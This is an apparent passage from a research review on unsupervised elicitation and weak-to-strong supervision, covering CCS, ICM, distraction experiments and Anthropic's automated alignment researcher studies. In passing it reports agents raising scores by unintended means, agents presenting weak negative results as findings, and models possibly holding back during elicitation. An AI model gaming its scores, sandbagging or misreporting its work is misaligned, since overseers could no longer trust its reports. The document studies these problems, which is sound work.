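Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this objection to CCS in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). CCS trains a probe on a model's activations and penalises it for inconsistent or unconfident answers. They proved that these two penalties have no particular connection to truth.

A probe can avoid any penalty by sorting questions according to an arbitrary yes-or-no property, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If it gives 1 to the "Yes" statement and 0 to the "No" statement when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, the two probabilities always sum to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the penalty is zero.

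A second proof covers probes with less extreme probabilities. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", subtracting both numbers from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8. The new pair is exactly as consistent as the old one but implies the opposite answer. It is also as confident, under a symmetrical version of the confidence penalty that the team used to remove a bias towards low probabilities. Doing this for only some questions can turn any probe into a probe for any pattern of answers, without changing the total penalty.

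These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can represent them. The team therefore ran experiments, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model.

- **A random word.** The task was to judge whether a film review was positive. The researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many CCS runs sorted the reviews perfectly by the last word.
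- **A stated opinion.** Each prompt said what a character called Alice, an expert, thought of the review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. On a model trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.
- **An implied opinion.** In a task about the topics of short texts, Alice's worked examples were right except when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs gave the answer Alice would have given. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic.

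Runs of CCS within each experiment differed only in the probe's random starting values, so chance alone could decide whether a probe learned the topic or Alice's view of it. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, which means the right answers were available in the activations but the unsupervised methods picked out something else. The researchers caution that the probe in the second experiment may be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, rather than Alice's opinion.

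Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind expected later methods to have the same problem, even with stricter consistency rules. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be consistent. Burns had suggested that only a few truth-like features would exist, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be far too many.

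### How far mutual predictability helps

Wen and colleagues accept this criticism of CCS and present mutual predictability as the solution. Mutual predictability does exclude most of the labellings in DeepMind's proofs. For example, if the labels depend on the number of letters in each question, a model is unlikely to infer the rule from the other examples, so the labelling will score badly.

Mutual predictability can be higher for wrong labels when they follow a feature the model notices easily. Suppose every review comes with Alice's opinion and the model, after reading the other examples, gives a probability of 0.98 to labels that follow Alice and 0.90 to labels that follow the review. (These numbers are invented.) Each label adds about −0.02 to the sum of log probabilities in the first case and −0.11 in the second, so ICM's score is higher for the wrong labelling. The consistency rules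 don't help, because Alice never calls the same review both positive and negative. Mutual predictability therefore rules out features the model can't infer from examples, but among the rest it is highest for the one that is easiest to infer.

The wording of ICM's task gives it some protection, since the first labels depend on how the model understands words such as "helpful". But DeepMind's prompts also asked about the sentiment of the review, and the probes still tracked Alice's opinion. The ICM paper reports no experiment with a planted distraction like this one.

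In a small side experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe that used a version of mutual predictability, and it performed about as well as CCS. They attribute this to both methods pushing a probe to separate two groups of statements by as wide a margin as possible, which makes the mutual predictability term much like the CCS confidence penalty when applied to probes. Roger, who supervised that work, commented on Wen and colleagues' forum post that his excitement about ICM would depend on how it handled harder cases, such as a model that knows what people want to hear when this differs from what it believes to be true.

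### A professor's opinion, politics and toxicity

Canavan and colleagues, in the same group, built datasets for such cases. They gave each method only what developers might have for a task beyond human ability: a pretrained model, unlabelled examples of the task, and labelled examples of a much easier task. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The researchers used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM. The other methods included CCS and a probe that uses *principal component analysis* (PCA) to find the direction in which the activations vary most. They trained an easy-to-hard probe on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. As in earlier tests of CCS, they used labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true".

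The first datasets contained a feature that was likely to be more salient than the truth. In one, the model saw a maths problem with a correct and an incorrect solution and had to pick the correct one. The researchers added a line saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, so a method that ignored the line would have lost no accuracy. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers instead gave one solution extra punctuation, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed its tense, within 2.

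The other datasets used features that were already in the data. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with unrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, the labels from every method followed political leaning. With a prompt about whether it was factually correct, they still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy, except for some of the ensembles described below. The 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information to judge whether many of these statements are true, but that alone would not make the labels follow political leaning.

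Civil Comments is a collection of reader comments from news sites. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping gave labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. These two results are the most relevant to ICM, which depends on a short task description to indicate the right concept, because naming the concept plainly in the prompt was not enough for most methods.

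### Training sets with few bad examples

In the usual benchmarks, about half the examples are true and half are false, but real data may be far from balanced. For example, if developers want to find the rare cases in which an AI system does something malicious, nearly all their examples will be harmless.

CCS should suffer from this because it first subtracts from each statement's activation the average for its group, "Yes" or "No". If every claim in the training set is wrong, every "Yes" statement is false and every "No" statement is true, so subtracting the averages should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words.

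On GSM8K, the results only half matched this prediction. When all the solutions in the training set were correct, CCS and PCA probes did much worse than with balanced data. When all were incorrect, the probes did at least as well as with balanced data, which surprised the researchers.

A more realistic test used 3,438 sequences of ten computer commands. In the safe ones, an AI agent tried to do its assigned task. In the malicious ones, it also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. The researchers measured *AUROC*, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

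When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe is not trained on these sequences, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, on which CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. Surprisingly, the best malware detector was a probe trained on number comparisons, but the gap between the two models suggests that such transfer is not reliable.

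The scores may also overstate how well the methods work. In 58% of the safe sequences, but none of the malicious ones, a weaker model had written at least one command. A method could use that difference to classify the sequences without judging safety.

### Questions with no right answer

The last dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that are matters of value, half of the problem being that no label for them is correct. A good method would give high scores to right solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to the political claims. To measure this, the researchers compared how widely the scores spread on each kind of question:

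relative confidence = ½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²)

Here G is the scores on maths and P is the scores on political claims. Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and μ is the average. If the variance is 9 on maths and 1 on politics, with equal averages, relative confidence is 4.5 / 5, or 90%. Relative confidence is 50% if the method treats both kinds of question alike.

Some methods ranked maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. Their predictions were roughly as confident on political claims as on maths solutions. A probe trained on correct labels, with a target of 0.5 for the political claims, did well, so the model's activations contained enough information to do better.

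The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to separate maths from politics, which the researchers blame partly on the artificial mixture. Bootstrapping judged the maths well, then treated the political claims as ordinary facts. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary on Anthropic's blog by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. That failure would be hard to spot in practice because the political labels look just like the maths labels.

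### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tested two ways to make the methods more robust. One is *ensembling*, which combines many probes in the hope that some of them track the truth. They added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, either random or from PCA. In the version without labels, each new probe's scores are added if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and subtracted if it doesn't.

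The other remedy is to add easy labelled data. The simplest version trains one probe using the CCS penalties on the hard examples and ordinary supervised training on the easy ones. Another version combines both remedies by weighting each probe in an ensemble according to how well it does on the easy examples. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy data counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

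No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods to track accuracy rather than political leaning on LIAR, but they still tracked toxicity on Civil Comments. Agreement among probes is a weak guide when the distraction is salient, since most of the probes may be tracking the distraction. The researchers also tried Cluster-Norm, an earlier method that sorts activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average. It made no appreciable difference on the maths problems with the professor's opinion.

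The study did not test fine-tuning, which Wen and colleagues used for many of their best results, or weak-to-strong training. The 2023 confidence loss also trains a model towards its own predictions, so it may share the weakness. But a weak supervisor's labels could steer the student away from a distraction that doesn't affect the supervisor. The study also did not consider models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

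### Failures that nobody sees

The researchers found all these failures because they had golden labels for testing. Developers would use unsupervised elicitation when they had no such labels. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method were sorting cases by a feature other than lawbreaking, the developers might find out only after it had failed catastrophically.

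They could not detect the problem from ICM's score, because a labelling by toxicity can be confident, free of contradictions and highly predictable, which is all that the score measures. Good results on GSM8K would not rule it out either, because the truth is probably quite salient there.

DeepMind's experiments suggest a partial check that needs no golden labels. Developers can add a random word or a character's opinion to their own unlabelled data and measure whether the method follows it, because they know where they put it. Large disagreements between runs with different random starts would be another warning sign. But a planted distraction only tests for problems that somebody has thought of, and runs can all agree on the same wrong feature.

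The same obstacle makes it hard to measure a method's *calibration*, meaning whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. When a commenter on Wen and colleagues' post asked researchers to report it, the reply was that nobody can be very sure of a classifier's calibration without labelled data that resembles the cases that matter, and such data is hard to produce. Under Shrivastava and colleagues' post, a reader worried that developers would add training examples until a method passed the latest stress test and then stop. One of the researchers answered that a method would be worth using if it solved about 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people.

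### What "correct" means for moral judgements

Alizadeh and colleagues, who used ICM to label everyday moral judgements, also tried it on ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios grouped by moral theory. ICM did best on commonsense morality, raising accuracy from 65% to 86% with the smaller Llama model and from 67% to 96% with Mistral-7B. It did worst on utilitarian comparisons, where the task is to pick the more pleasant of two situations. Accuracy there rose from 52% to 60% with the smaller Llama model and from 76% to 82% with the larger one.

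They conclude that pretrained models have significant latent moral reasoning abilities, but the labels support a narrower claim, because a "correct" answer is one that a particular group of people largely agreed on. The everyday judgements come from Norm Bank, whose creators describe it as a record of what the participants thought, not a standard of right conduct. For ETHICS, English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain judged the scenarios, and the dataset's creators discarded the ambiguous ones.

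Widely shared opinions are also likely to be salient to a model trained on human writing, so these benchmarks reward the tendency toward salient answers that caused errors elsewhere. Marking every liberal claim as correct counted as an error for bootstrapping because the researchers had decided that the claims had no right answer. A moral benchmark would score the same behavior as accurate wherever the annotators shared the opinion. High scores show that ICM can recover common moral opinion without labels, which may be useful, but they can't show what it would do where that opinion is mistaken.

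A third test contains 8,094 statements that a particular group of people has, or should have, a particular human right, and a model fails whenever it doesn't affirm the right. The pretrained models failed in 11.97% of cases on average, their chat versions in 9.85%, and ICM in 4.1%. But a method that answered "True" to everything would never fail, and ICM is known to drift towards giving every example the same label. Some of the statements are also doubtful as descriptions of the world, since many people can't exercise these rights in practice. All the models failed less often on statements that people *should* have a right, so some of the failures on statements that people *have* a right may have been accurate answers.

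## Automated researchers working on weak-to-strong supervision

ICM can settle on the wrong concept because it gets very little outside information about which one its developers want. A weak supervisor provides some information on every example, even if many of its labels are wrong. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the 2023 set-up, in which a weak model supervises a strong one, and had AI agents look for better ways to do it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* calls these agents *automated alignment researchers* (AARs). Each agent proposes ideas, runs experiments and analyses the results on its own. Two of the co-authors, Leike and Kirchner, were also on the 2023 team.

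### From generalization to supervision

The 2023 experiments tested how far a student model generalizes beyond its supervisor's labels. Wen and colleagues ask how to get a student to perform as well as it would with correct labels when only a weak supervisor is available. They call this problem weak-to-strong *supervision* and allow methods "with or without leveraging generalization". A method may train on the weak labels, discard some of them, read the student's activations, use the student's own answers, or combine these.

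The measure is still performance gap recovered (PGR). A high PGR used to mean that the student had learned something better than the labels it trained on. Under the new rules, a method can score well while making little use of the supervisor, so PGR now measures how much of the student's ability a method brings out, whatever information it uses. Even unsupervised elicitation has a PGR, because the weak model's accuracy is still the bottom of the scale.

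The team chose this problem largely because a computer can score the results. An agent can find out within hours whether a new training method worked, without anyone having to judge the quality of its research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the task "crisp", unlike the "fuzzier" tasks that make up much of alignment research, and says the company deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation".

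Anthropic also gives a more ambitious reason. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked in many domains, developers could use those methods to train agents on fuzzy tasks, such as deciding the scope of a research project, with people's unreliable judgements of that work as the weak labels. This depends on the methods working outside the setting where the agents found them.

### Models, data and the human baseline

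The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion. The researchers wanted a large performance gap, a teacher that did better than chance, and models small enough to fine-tune in under two hours. The gap between the two models is still modest compared with the widest gaps in 2023.

All three tasks ask for one of two answers. Each has an ordinary test set and one made of different or harder material.

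| Task | Training and ordinary test data | Different or harder test data |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two chat replies | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Judging solutions to maths problems | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 |
| Judging computer code | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

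The agents developed their methods on the chat data, and the researchers held out maths and coding to test whether the methods transferred. The chat task is a form of reward modelling, which was the hardest of the 2023 problems, but it uses different data and much smaller models.

To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand:

- training the student on all the weak labels
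- training it only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, in a version based on the student's answers without any examples
- *critic training*, which uses reinforcement learning to make the student write critiques that help the teacher judge

They also tried a carefully optimized prompt with no training. The best PGR on the chat data was 0.23. Earlier work by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, suggests that such tuning is hard. The group tried several changes to weak-to-strong training with Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, and only an added confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

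### Nine agents and 800 hours

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each in a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from the others. They had the baseline code and tools for training models, and they exchanged findings and code through a shared forum and storage system. The sandboxes contained no correct labels. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR.

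After the agents had run for a combined 800 hours over five days, their best method had a PGR of 0.97, meaning the student performed almost as well as one trained on correct labels. Computing and model use cost about $18,000 in total, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had several advantages over the two researchers. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The forum post *Takes on automating alignment* suggests that people could have beaten the agents with the same number of experiments. That may be true, but running so many experiments cheaply is a large part of what the agents offer. Anthropic similarly suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", an intuitive sense of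 which ideas will work.

The 0.97 is also probably a little too high. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so the test set guided their search, and the reported figure is their best result. The agents also raised their scores in some ways the researchers had not intended, and the researchers disqualified the entries they detected. More fundamentally, the search depended on correct labels, which the agents never saw but the server used to calculate PGR. On a task that nobody can check, developers would have no such labels, so they would have to find a method on other tasks and hope that it transferred.

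People made one other important contribution by giving each agent a different starting direction, which was short and vague. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, quotes the example "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation" in his newsletter *Import AI 454*. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, and progressed more slowly, but they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

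In development runs, agents performed worse when given more detailed guidance. They did less well with a fixed workflow (propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, and so on) than with none. Without one, they tended to run a small experiment to check an idea's main assumption before starting a full training run. A long list of specific ideas prepared in advance also lowered performance, partly because many ideas that sounded good did not work. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons at full scale.

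### Joining weak labels to the model's own signals

The researchers describe in detail five of the agents' methods, whose PGRs on the chat data range from 0.62 to 0.93. The best one combines weak labels with contrast-consistent search (CCS) in four stages.

The student reads each pair of replies in both orders. The method trains a contrast-consistent search (CCS) probe on each layer to find a direction in the activations that gives consistent and confident answers across the two orders, and keeps the probe with the lowest penalty. CCS alone doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the reading that agrees with the teacher on most examples. The teacher only has to be right more often than not for this to work, provided the probe has found the right feature.

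Each example gets a weight that determines how often it appears in training. If the probe and the teacher agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower one multiplied by a small number. Suppose the probe is 0.9 confident, the teacher is 0.7 confident and the small number is 0.1 (an invented value). The weight is 0.9 if they agree and 0.07 if they don't, so disputed examples rarely appear in the student's training.

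**A first round of training.** The student makes one pass through the reweighted data, with the teacher's labels as its targets.

**Refinement without labels.** The method then adjusts the student with an *evolution strategy*, which makes a small random change to the parameters, tries the exact opposite change as well, and moves the parameters towards whichever scores better. The score for each example, averaged over 200 unlabelled training examples, is

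score = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the reply that comes first in the original order, and *q* is the probability it gives to the reply that comes first after the two are swapped. The left-hand factor rewards consistency, because *p* and *q* should sum to 1. The right-hand factor rewards confidence. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that gives 0.9 to whichever reply comes first gets only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and one that always answers 0.5 gets 0.

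These are the same two requirements as in CCS, applied to the student's answers instead of a probe's. As with CCS, a student that reverses every judgement meets them equally well. With *p* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.8, it also scores 0.72. The weak labels therefore have to point the student in the right direction in the earlier stages, before the refinement makes its judgements more consistent. The method repeats the whole procedure from 16 random starts, drops outliers and averages the remaining results. It reached a PGR of 0.93.

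Another method, *EM posterior*, scored 0.78. It models the teacher's errors. The pretrained student first judges each pair of replies using several differently worded prompts, with the replies shown in both orders. These answers give a *prior*, an initial probability that reply A is better. The method then estimates, for each example, how often the teacher would choose A when A is better and when B is better. These rates depend on features such as the teacher's confidence, the stability of the student's answers across prompts, and whether student and teacher agree. No correct labels are available, so the method picks the rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.

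Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then combines the two. Suppose the student gives A a probability of 0.8, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher chooses B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better, the new probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.32 / 0.46 ≈ 0.70

The teacher's label lowers the student's probability for A, but A is still the more likely answer. If the teacher chose B 5% of the time when A was correct and 95% of the time when B was correct, the probability for A would fall to 0.17. If the teacher were guessing, the probability would stay at 0.8. The method trains the student on these probabilities, uses the trained student to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and repeats. This is a form of *expectation maximization* (EM), a standard way to estimate two unknowns that depend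 on each other.

At any point in training, the 2023 confidence loss gave the student's own answers the same weight, α, on every example. EM posterior in effect sets a separate weight for each example, relying on the teacher where the teacher seems reliable and on the student elsewhere.

The other three methods use the student's own signals to different degrees.

| Method | PGR on chat data | What the weak teacher contributes | What the student contributes |
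|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with an evolution strategy | 0.93 | Labels for training, and which end of the probe means "better" | A direction in its activations, and the consistency of its answers |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Labels, discounted by estimated error rates | Its answers to several prompts |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Labels for training | Whether each label fits the pattern in its activations |
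| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Labels, and the confidence that decides which to train on first | Nothing beyond its pretraining |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Labels, which the method replaces with predictions from models trained on them | How quickly it learns from each example |

Overlap density is surprisingly close to ICM. One of its tests is whether a simple classifier, trained on the weak labels of other examples, can predict an example's label from the student's activations. ICM's mutual predictability tests much the same thing, but overlap density gets its labels from a teacher and discards the ones that fit badly instead of changing them.

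On the chat data, methods that used only the weak labels or only the student's own answers scored at most 0.23 after the researchers tuned them, while all the methods that mixed the two heavily scored above 0.7. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because the agents' methods differ from the baselines in other ways, such as averaging 16 runs.

### Transfer to maths, coding and Claude Sonnet 4

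To test whether the methods depended on the chat data, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to maths and coding. They could adjust settings but not add or remove any part of a method. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which Anthropic says was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. The researchers attribute this to its heavy reliance on the student's unaided answers, which are much poorer for code than for maths.

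The researchers could change the settings for these two datasets and needed some score to adjust them by, so the datasets were not wholly unseen. Even so, 0.94 on maths is strong evidence that the best method works beyond one set of chat data. The coding result suggests that the method is limited by the quality of the student's own signals, which it draws on.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data about which chat replies people find helpful. The best configuration improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* mentions this failure in its headline.

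The two official accounts differ on which method the trial tested. Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective" method, and The Decoder repeats this, but the technical report identifies it as EM posterior, which scored 0.78 on the chat data, well below the best method's 0.97. The trial therefore shows that one good method failed to transfer to a larger model, but not whether the best one would transfer.

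The researchers attribute the failure to the student's prior. They measured the pretrained Claude model's preferences between replies from a single choice of "A" or "B", and these preferences were too weak to correct many of the supervisor's labels. They did not try letting the model reason before choosing, and they suspect that they asked the question badly. That is plausible, since pretrained Llama also did no better than guessing on Alpaca until it had examples in its prompt. A natural next test would be to use labels from ICM or bootstrapping as the prior.

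Agents mostly failed with ideas that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt, because the small models were not capable enough. These ideas might work better on large models. Wen and colleagues recommend that agents work on several datasets at once and that researchers then test the results on new datasets.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

In a successor study released in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train small models to stop misbehaving in ten specific ways, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, and complying with harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They chose these behaviors partly because public benchmarks already measure them and because people are slow at proposing a fix, testing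 it and checking for side effects.

The other reason was safety. They cite *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, in which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what a model's results on an honesty test imply about its behaviour in use, and combining ten papers that seem to support the same conclusion but share a hidden assumption. If people approve or reject the agents' work on such tasks, the remaining errors will be the ones people are least likely to notice. This could happen even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

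With a benchmark, an agent can find out whether its fix worked without a human reviewer, but somebody still has to choose the benchmark and decide what a good score means. Bowkis and colleagues count interpreting the score as one of the hard tasks, and they note that even work that looks easy to score contains many small judgement calls. Chen's team seems to have moved towards this view. In the version first posted on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The later version has a more modest title and refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations".

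For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They could read a survey of earlier research that other agents had prepared. A monitoring model checked the code for each proposed method and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Each method that passed had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

The score for each benchmark is like PGR but involves no weak supervisor:

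gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and a perfect score is 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so that a method could not do well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%.

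Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and on almost all of the tests with Petri, a tool in which one model uses invented scenarios to draw out bad behaviour in another. When the agents worked on a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalize.

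These methods are closer to unsupervised elicitation than to weak-to-strong supervision in the 2023 sense, since no teacher labels the examples. Most of them (74%) built training data from the target model's own outputs. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for some of the same benchmarks. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the people 20%, but this compares the agents' best method in each run with the average of six human proposals. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was much smaller, at 20% according to the same summary. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.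 Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

Thirty runs that started from a researcher's proposal did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although assigning different directions had helped a lot in April. The August agents used a newer model and read a survey of the literature first, and either could explain the change. The guidance also differed, with vague hints in April and complete proposals in August.

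The claim that the methods preserved the models' other abilities needs more caution. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its score on a test of maths, general knowledge or instruction-following was clearly below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could pass despite a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check can rule out a collapse, but it can miss a 10-point loss, which a user would probably notice.

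### A weaker model training a stronger one

One experiment in the August study comes closer to the 2023 problem because it reverses the usual relationship and has a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some training with alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158, so the supervisor was only slightly weaker.

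Sonnet 5 designed sets of training data rather than labeling examples, and Petri scored the model trained on each set for all ten failures together. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets in about 60 hours. The best set, about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public data, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

The weak supervisor has a different role here than in 2023, when its mistakes went straight into the student's training labels. The weaker model now proposes what to train on, and an outside measurement determines which proposal is kept, so bad proposals do little harm as long as the measurement is sound.

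Anthropic calls the winning data about 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That ratio is hard to interpret because the production training covers much more than ten kinds of failure, and because the agent chose its best data using the same type of audit that produced the final score. Chen's team did not test whether the improvement would last through the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that a frontier model normally goes through.

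### Outside evidence

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a replication of the 0.97 result as of early December 2026, although the code and data are public. The closest parallel is *Athanor* (2026), in which four agents turned the same student model, Qwen3-4B-Base, into a general assistant in 104 hours for about $12,000. Their model scored 67.3 on the tests used in development, against 66.5 for Qwen's own assistant built from the same base, and 48.2 against 47.9 on tests the agents did not know existed. No weak supervisor was involved, and much of the public training data came from stronger models, so this is not a test of weak-to-strong supervision. But it makes it more plausible that agents can train this model well against a score and that the gains carry over to hidden tests.

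Agents have done much worse on research without an automatic score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, class the April study among tasks that a program can check, and describe its human baseline as a "bounded human comparison". For their own test, they gave the research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Opus 4.8, the model behind most of the August study. The agents had six days and $3,000 in model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference submissions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

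The agents handled all the engineering without help but showed poor judgement. They tested ideas on small, hand-made datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They finished with more than half of their budget unspent. A repeat of one question with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. But the agents in this test had to work out for themselves when an approach had stalled, while an agent that gets a PGR after every attempt can see this from its scores. In the Anthropic studies, people had already made the corresponding judgements when they chose the problem, the data and the measure of success.

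## The case for supervising superhuman models this way

People can score a small model's judgements of chat replies against answers they already have. This research is meant for models that outperform people, when people would have no answers for much of the models' work. Wen and co-authors have made four claims about that situation.

- Unsupervised elicitation can bring out a model's skills "without being bounded by the ability of humans", as Wen and colleagues put it in the ICM paper.
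- It should beat human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks in question, even though 5,000 human labels beat it on Claude 4 Sonnet.
- People will still have to write the principles a model should follow and check how it interprets them, because the method gives only "limited control" over the model's behaviour, in the words of Wen and colleagues' summary.
- A general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with problems whose results nobody can score, according to Wen and colleagues in their 2026 report on automated researchers.

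For unsupervised elicitation to work on a superhuman model, four things have to be true:

1. The pretrained model already has the concept that developers want.
2. The model finds this concept more readily than people's mistaken version of it.
3. The model does not hold back.
4. People can check the result without labels.

### Abilities that come after pretraining

Wen and colleagues cite work by Yue and colleagues as evidence that pretrained models already have most of what they need. Yue and colleagues measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. When *k* is large, pretrained models can match or beat versions that have since gone through reinforcement learning. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 90%. The pretrained model already had a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so the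 training made an existing ability reliable rather than adding a new one.

Later experiments narrow this finding. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the pretrained model's level, but only on tasks that pretraining had not covered heavily and when the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard. Yue and colleagues had tested maths and coding, which pretraining covers well. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that standard training with sparse rewards could not teach a model behaviours it didn't already produce occasionally. A dense and accurate reward could teach it behaviours that the pretrained model almost never showed, which contradicts the view Wen and colleagues rely on.

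*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests measuring whether the pretrained model ever produces a full solution in a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each component skill separately. A model that produces full solutions needs only amplification. One that has the skills but doesn't combine them has to learn to do so, and one that lacks the skills has to acquire them. ICM should work well when a model needs only amplification and can do little when it lacks the skills. The middle case is less clear, because ICM has the model judge answers, which may be easier than producing them.

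When a trained model shows a new behaviour, its developers usually can't tell whether the pretrained model lacked it, rarely showed it, or had seen it in its training text. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gets around this by training a small model from scratch on chains of rewriting rules, so that every step the model takes can be checked against the rules.

The premise is more likely to hold for concepts than for the skill of applying them. A pretrained model surely has some concept of code that does what the user asked. But checking whether a million lines of code do so takes a skill that the model may get mostly from reinforcement learning, if it gets it at all. Developers could run ICM after reinforcement learning, since the algorithm needs only a probability for each label. However, Wen and colleagues report no experiments that do this, and running ICM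 at that stage would weaken the case for believing that the model does not hold back.

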